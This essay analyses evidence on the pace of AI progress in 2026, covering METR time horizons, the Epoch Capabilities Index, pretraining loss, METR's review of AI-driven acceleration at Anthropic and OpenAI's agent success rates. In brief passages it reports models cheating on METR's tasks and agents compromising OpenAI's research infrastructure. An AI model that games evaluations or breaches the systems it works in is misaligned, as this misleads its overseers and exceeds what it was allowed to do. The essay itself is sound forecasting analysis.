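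Later results narrow the ranges. Starting from 12 hours, the three doubling times give horizons of about 30, 53 and 70 hours by November. According to Faisal's account of METR's update, the best models can finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. That figure is too rough to choose between the rows, but it makes the top of the February interval very unlikely. If a model had a 66-hour horizon in February, even the slowest trend would have led to models at 160 hours by November. The earliest dates in the table can therefore be dropped, though with some reservation because METR changed its tasks in between.

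These are dates for self-contained, mostly checkable work, not for superintelligence.

### The ECI in late 2026

The ECI offers a check because it can still measure models that pass nearly all of METR's tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the maths benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

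In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra moved to the top of the index. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 on November 11 and listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points above Lee's figure. The two figures for GPT-6 Astra probably differ because Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift the scores of old models, according to its *Epoch Capabilities Index* page.

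It is unclear whether Fable 5.2's score of 174 marks a new acceleration. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was about six points above that, or five or six months ahead, but six points is also about the width of the uncertainty interval on a single score. Gemini 3 Pro's 154, for instance, had an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

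Benjamin Todd had considered the same question that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, after Claude Mythos looked well ahead of trend on Anthropic's own version of the index. He thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, perhaps with Anthropic catching up on tests where it had lagged, or an increase in training compute too large for the company to keep repeating. He considered general agentic skills and more productive researchers less likely explanations, but did not rule them out. He proposed checking whether the next big releases were also above trend on the ECI. Fable 5.2 was, which is evidence of an acceleration, but several more such releases would be needed to establish a new slope.

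The ECI and METR's time horizons at least agree. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's larger suite. When the index launched, five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 to 169 converts to 33 to 50 hours, in line with METR's estimate of a working week. Fable 5.2's score of 174 converts to about 100 hours, less than one doubling short of a work-month. If the old conversion still holds, that would fit the two faster rows of the table much better than the slow one.

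### A steeper fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on November 22. Language models first learn through pretraining, in which they predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly they predict, usually as log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely continuations. Pretraining loss does not saturate as benchmark scores do, because it keeps improving with better models until only the unpredictable part of the text is left.

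OpenAI reported the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity was falling by 2% a year and now falls by 14%.

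The ratio is so large partly because the earlier fall was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If that is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it will flatten when the backlog of research runs out. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems fair, because one company's data is not enough to tell a backlog from a lasting change of pace.

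There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the figures may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Even a perfect measurement of loss would cover only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, which also falls over time, and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. This omission is large, since GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Loss therefore hardly moved during the speed-up that Epoch AI found, and it began to fall quickly more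 than a year later, so the 2026 break can't confirm the one in 2024. The 2026 break may be a second source of progress besides reinforcement learning, in which case the trends of 2024 and 2025 would understate future progress.

### Do the units mean anything?

In *General capability*, the essay that contrasts AI capability with temperature, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects that we cannot speak of acceleration without a scale of equal steps.

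Time horizons show the difficulty most clearly. Lewis takes METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. If time horizons measured capability directly, the step between these two versions would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. Plotting the share of METR's tasks that models pass, instead of their time horizons, turns the exponential into a fairly straight line with a bend in 2024, because every extra 6% of tasks passed corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. The ECI looks less dramatic, but it also relies on an assumption, that equal steps on its scale are equal gains in capability.

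Lewis also has a more specific explanation for the 2024 break. Around then, benchmark designers began to publish many tests of maths, coding and reasoning that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests do, by a factor he estimates at about 1.5. A model that improved at a steady rate would climb faster on these tests. METR's suite may have a similar change in task type, because its bend comes where models have passed about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the single-step tasks end and the longer ones begin. If so, the ECI and METR's horizon would share a distortion, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a change, shows no break, as Lewis's explanation predicts. Epoch AI's explanation, that nobody trained models for WeirdML's conditions, predicts the same. Lewis calls his evidence far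 from conclusive.

Some conclusions hold despite the objection. Models that score higher are generally better, whatever the units. Epoch AI's cross-validation still shows that two lines predicted later scores better than one did. The date of a concrete event, such as an AI finishing half of METR-style tasks that take a person a month, is the same whether the axis shows hours, logarithms or ECI points. Forecasters still have to assume that whichever curve has fitted so far will continue, but they can check that assumption against later models.

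Claims about amounts of capability are harder to justify. "AI is improving twice as fast" is true of an index but may be false of what people care about. Claims about superintelligence are harder still, because nobody has established what ECI score or time horizon it would correspond to. A line through scores of 150 and 174 can be extended to 200 or 300, but Lewis asks why anyone should care about 300. He would rather look at concrete consequences such as unemployment, revenue or security incidents, where a doubling is easy to interpret.

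## METR's assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic

Epoch AI could date the speed-up from published scores, but those scores don't show what caused it. METR looked for the cause inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up was due to AI.

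### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR did the work from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its findings on November 5. According to a blog summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

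Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its unreleased models and the date on which most employees could first use each one. The dates are valuable because a model can start to speed up research as soon as staff have it, and some models are never released to the public. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to them.

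Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was allowed to say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in the methods for building models), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

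Readers can still examine the benchmark trend, including the points for unreleased models, and see how much the estimate changes under other assumptions, but they cannot check why METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI or why it found no bottleneck likely to stop the speed-up. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled these questions, since, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it.

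METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

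### How much faster the models are improving

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one growth rate to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after it. The second was 1.9 times the first. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before. Other ways of doing the analysis gave other answers:

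| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, before Anthropic's newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 95% interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When the best models pass nearly everything on most tests, that assumed distribution largely determines how many points the last few hard tasks are worth. Changing it gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so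 METR's confidence in a figure near 2 must come partly from the redacted evidence.

METR gives two possible explanations for why its estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. In that case, 1.4 is probably more accurate. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and make Anthropic's own data the better guide. The acceleration in Epoch AI's public index is closer to the lower figure. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the best score on the index rose by about 19 points a year, which is 1.4 times Epoch AI's September trend of 14. This is only a rough check, because it depends on two record scores and the 14-point trend already includes some of the same months.

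METR also says its estimate could be too high because an earlier period at Anthropic was unusually slow. nostalgebraist offers some support for this, observing that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. If Anthropic was partly catching up, its doubling is a poor guide to the pace of the whole industry.

The unreleased models also help show whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or moved to a faster pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. The newer internal models continue the steeper line, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That weakens the case for a fluke, one of two explanations Todd favoured in the spring. The other was an unusually large increase in computing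 power. METR's data on training compute weaken that explanation too, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

All of this concerns tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messy tasks, so the finding does not resolve Epoch AI's earlier doubt about its own measures.

### How METR arrived at 80 percent

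METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It first ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, a faster increase in training compute. It then asked employees what had changed. One researcher said that colleagues had often skipped experiments that would take a day or two to code, and that AI now lets them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the acceleration.

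METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the pace picked up in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the reasons for this judgment were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. The 80% is thus a subjective estimate by people who saw far more evidence than they could publish, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

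Cotra's account of research suggests how the main cause of the acceleration could shift from hiring to AI while the pace stayed the same. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. The human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at double speed without faster growth in compute. A burst of hiring could therefore have started the acceleration in 2025 but not sustained it.

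The effect of AI's 80% share depends on the size of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI then raises it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. If the true acceleration is only 1.4 times, the same share means AI raises the pace by a factor of about 1.3.

AI accelerates work at Anthropic mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding does not settle whether the acceleration will become self-reinforcing.

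### From code to uplift to acceleration

Uplift in people's work is usually smaller than the rise in code output, and the acceleration of AI progress is usually smaller still. The three are easy to confuse, but Anthropic's own figures show how much they differ.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa worked out what that implies for uplift, in a note with which some colleagues at METR disagree. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps them with nothing else. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, uplift U depends on the growth in code output M and the share of time spent coding β:

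U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Eight times the code makes researchers only 2.8 times as productive, because the thinking, writing and discussion that go with it have not increased.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that the speed of AI research is proportional to uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or 1.8. In Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, which this kind of help does not speed up. By these estimates, an eightfold increase in code speeds up overall progress by a factor of 2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3 ≈ 1.5.

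Kwa shows that when output has grown eightfold, the result of the first step hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time away from coding, and they could only have produced eight times as much code if AI made them at least 23 times as fast at it. The time this saves still gives an uplift of about 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding. They then need to be only about four times as fast, and the uplift is about 3.1.

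Code quality is a bigger worry, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.8, Kwa cuts the growth in useful output from 8 times to 4.4 times. If AI is also assumed to help less with high-stakes code, uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and they may enjoy working this way.

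Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, even though AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period. The model also leaves out any help AI gives outside coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.8. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

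Cotra works backward from a doubling of progress to the uplift that would produce it. Because some progress comes from larger training runs, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labor matter about equally, the uplift must be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because faster progress will already have used up the easy ideas. An uplift of 10 is equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

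Ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas, Greenblatt's formula gives a required uplift of about 5.3 for the same doubling. He thinks the exponent on uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. As the exponent rises over that range, the required uplift falls from about 21 to 4. Even an accurate productivity figure therefore gives only a rough estimate of acceleration.

### Why staff estimates of uplift are weak evidence

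Anthropic's employees have given some very high estimates of their own uplift from AI. In a March 2026 company survey, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. In informal emoji-reaction polls in October, staff estimated an average uplift of about 12 times for their own work with the most capable internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The fourfold figure appeared in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant. An employee who says "four times" might mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, but some of those tasks were probably worth doing only because AI reduced the effort. A much stronger claim is that AI benefits the company as much as having employees do everything, including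 meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Greenblatt put this stronger kind of uplift at about 1.55 and suspected that well-informed Anthropic staff would agree more with that than with 4. If he became convinced that it was 4, his median date for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

Putting the different estimates of uplift through Greenblatt's formula shows how much rides on them:

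| Estimate | Uplift | Speed of research | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's calculation from merged code | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's March survey | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's October polls | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

METR found that AI was multiplying the pace by perhaps 1.7 in October, well above Greenblatt's forecast for the year, which Mowshowitz reports as 1.15 to 1.3. The finding does not prove the March survey right, because Anthropic's staff had better models by October. The October polls look too high on this formula, although Cotra points out that 12 is close to the roughly tenfold uplift in the longer calculation. That agreement would be more impressive if the poll questions had been clearly defined.

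Experimental evidence shows that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on issues in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each issue. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but Kwa recounts that on average it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI explains part of the slowdown, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with it. The developers also used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is very little evidence about the effect of late-2026 models. Their misjudgment is harder to dismiss, because they had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

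The trial may have missed some of AI's benefits. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, described holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended new projects were also left out because they were hard to define for the study, though AI might have helped more with them.

This problem was worse in METR's follow-up. By 2026 developers expected so much from AI that more of them held back the tasks where it would help most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also gave them less reason to accept working without it. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true benefit, although only a minority of developers and tasks were affected. Random assignment had protected the first trial from developers' flattering estimates of their own productivity, but it works only if developers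 are willing to work without AI on the tasks assigned to that condition.

METR then considered a larger survey, in which engineers and researchers reported an uplift of around 2x. It had separate questions about speed and value, because someone who finishes tasks three times as fast may spend the time saved on less valuable ones. The survey was better designed than an emoji poll, but it still relied on self-assessment.

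In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company used a formal staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence about the model.

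### Anthropic's threshold

These estimates help in applying Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

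In April, Anthropic had said it was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. It estimated that a doubling would require about ten times the uplift it was observing, or an uplift of 40 based on the survey's figure. Greenblatt thought this was far too high, and the later evidence supports him. When METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, even the generous October polls put uplift at 12.

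Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contained an updated threshold. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

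In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani quote their verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The criticism seems fair. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, but no measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public version could not have known that the margin was so thin.

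In the filing for its stock-market listing at the start of November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's assessment, thought that it already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The announcement is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it is not a second measurement confirming METR's.

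## OpenAI's and Google's records of AI agents at work

Anthropic withheld most of the internal evidence that METR found informative. OpenAI has published more, including how often AI agents succeed at the work its own researchers give them. It released the first figures in September 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026) and a second set on November 18. Three days later, Naam combined them with similar data Google had released about Gemini 4 and argued that AI performance on real work looks nothing like METR's chart or the forecasts that rely on it.

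### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's researchers give tasks to coding agents, which write code, run it and react to the results. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. To measure how often the agents succeed, the company had another AI agent review the sessions and classify the outcomes. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

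Unlike METR's tasks, which are fixed and scored automatically, OpenAI's tasks change from month to month and are judged by an AI, and all the human times are estimates. The advantage of OpenAI's data is that the tasks are whatever the researchers needed done, rather than tasks designed to be measurable.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate, since agents often do badly at work that is hard to judge. However, the November figures count only tasks that an agent finished without human intervention, which excludes tasks where the agent needed one correction but may still have saved a person most of a day's work. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

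EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main November results:

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March 2026 | Unassisted success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the second figure as a 75% failure rate, but agents finished some of those tasks with help.

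OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. In October the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures measure activity, and spending also rises when people switch to more expensive models.

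A survey of 101 people comes closer to measuring what the agents are worth. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. By this rough measure, OpenAI was still far from the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would be worth more to a company than all its human researchers. In September OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

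### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore overstate or understate the improvement in capability.

As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may stop delegating tasks that usually fail, which would raise the success rate even if the agents were no better. Suppose 30% of delegated tasks are monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and 70% are inference code, with a 25% success rate. The overall success rate is then 41%. If the shares are reversed, it is 63%. That 22-point gain, with the same agents, is almost as large as the 23-point gain OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours. The September post gives some reason to suspect this effect, because monitoring was among the uses that grew notably between January and August.

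But better agents also get harder assignments. A researcher who trusts an agent may give it vaguer instructions, or a problem that a colleague has already failed to solve. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for running agents, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. They found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI says its own researchers have also begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks.

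Testing the March agents on a sample of the October tasks would show how much of the rise came from better agents. Without such a test, there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

### Naam's ratios

Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, had already argued against a rapid take-off in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). In November he compared the time horizon that a model should have on METR's tasks, estimated from its ECI score, with the length of task at which agents succeed inside the company that made the model. At an 80% success rate, the estimated METR horizon was 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

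He also estimated that the leading edge of AI had a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4, a document that describes the model and its tests.

OpenAI's published success rates roughly confirm the 12-minute figure. If tasks in the two time bands took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the bands' geometric midpoints, METR's formula gives OpenAI's October agents a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

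The METR-style horizon in this comparison is less certain. If the ratio of 33 also uses an internal horizon of 12 minutes, the METR-style horizon is 6.6 hours, which is plausible. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score converts to 33 to 50 hours at 50% success, and METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives an 80% horizon of 5.5 to 12.5 hours. The 26.7-hour horizon looks too long because it is well above that range, and METR's November figure of about a working week at 50% implies only 7 to 10 hours at 80%. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore better supported than those of 133 and 177.

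In an addendum, Naam first addresses the objection that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this comparison. The objection does weaken the estimate, because METR's horizons for the newest models are unreliable. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as successes raised its estimated horizon above 270 hours, and that METR considered none of its three estimates robust. But a poor conversion can't account for the whole gap, because a ratio of 33 is five doublings, or about 25 ECI points, far more than the usual error in a score. Using METR's working week directly, without the ECI, still gives a ratio of 33 to 50.

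Part of the gap may come from how well the people used for comparison know the project. METR's horizons are based on newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a small set of METR's own tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, correcting for this would reduce a ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. Naam's explanation is that benchmark tasks must be gradable by a machine, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Both explanations are probably true, and a forecast of when AI can replace experienced staff has to account for both.

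The gap also depends on the success rate chosen. At a 50% success rate, METR's working week is about 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. The 80% standard is reasonable for work that nobody will check closely, but it nearly doubles the ratio.

### A lower level or a slower rate?

A constant gap of five doublings would delay a forecast by 18 months if the doubling time were 3.6 months, or by about three years if it were seven months. If the gap were widening, the forecast would also have the wrong slope.

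Naam believes the slope is wrong. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If capabilities rose by 14 ECI points a year, as Epoch AI estimated, and the horizon doubled with every five points, it should have nearly doubled in those four months.

OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check over a longer period. The table applies METR's formula to the two success rates for each month. The last row shows the result if a fifth of the tasks were impossible.

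| Horizon of OpenAI's agents on delegated work | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% success, if a fifth of tasks are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

At 80% success, the time horizon grows as slowly as Naam says. At 50%, it grows faster than METR's long-run trend but slower than the recent one. The two differ because the agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length and held down the 80% horizon. Kwa had warned about this effect. The 80% figures are also extrapolations, because both time bands contain tasks much longer than those horizons.

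The last row bears on another objection in Naam's addendum, that some of the tasks researchers set are impossible, perhaps because an idea doesn't work or the agent lacks access to a file. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Removing that fifth from the October figures lengthens the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes, which closes less than a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. It has a much bigger effect on the rate, cutting the doubling time from 19 months to 6. The true share of impossible tasks is unknown, and a fifth may be too high, but the doubling time depends so much on this share that conclusions about the rate are not secure.

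Changes in delegation could have a similar effect. On the October curve, doubling the horizon raises success on a given task only from 80% to 86%. If researchers had meanwhile started delegating tasks that were slightly harder for their length, and this lowered success by six points, the success rate would not have shown the doubling at all. Naam's period also includes July 20, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions, so teams had to rework their procedures, which may also have made some of the agents' work harder.

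In March, agents succeeded at 23% of tasks of two to four hours. In October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Unless easier assignments explain the gain, the length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This comparison doesn't depend on a fitted curve. There is good evidence for a much lower level but only weak evidence, mostly from the 80% standard, for a slower rate.

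### Anthropic's different measure

Naam's remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the leading edge of AI with work at two particular companies, but not those of 33 and 41, which compare each company's model with the company's own record. Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment irresponsible.

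Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. Because it doesn't give a success rate, it can't be converted into a time horizon and compared with OpenAI's.

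The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that such a chart does not imply that an intelligence explosion is near. He treats delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process and making faster progress as separate steps. He says many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship new versions only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI research has already gained more from AI than the software teams Narayanan describes. That gain came mostly from AI helping people, so it doesn't refute his point about the work between tasks.

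### Work that passes a test but is not good enough

Other evidence supports Naam's view of the level. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They may have finished far fewer than 65% of the tasks to a usable standard, because a research plan that meets two-thirds of its requirements usually has to be revised.

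Software maintainers made the same kind of judgment about code when they rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. If they rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, the usable success rate would never exceed 50%, and the 80% horizon would be zero however many tests the model passed. This is an extreme case of the sensitivity in Naam's figures. It also shows why the growth rate needs separate evidence, since with a constant rejection rate of one half, the number of usable changes would grow as fast as the number that pass.

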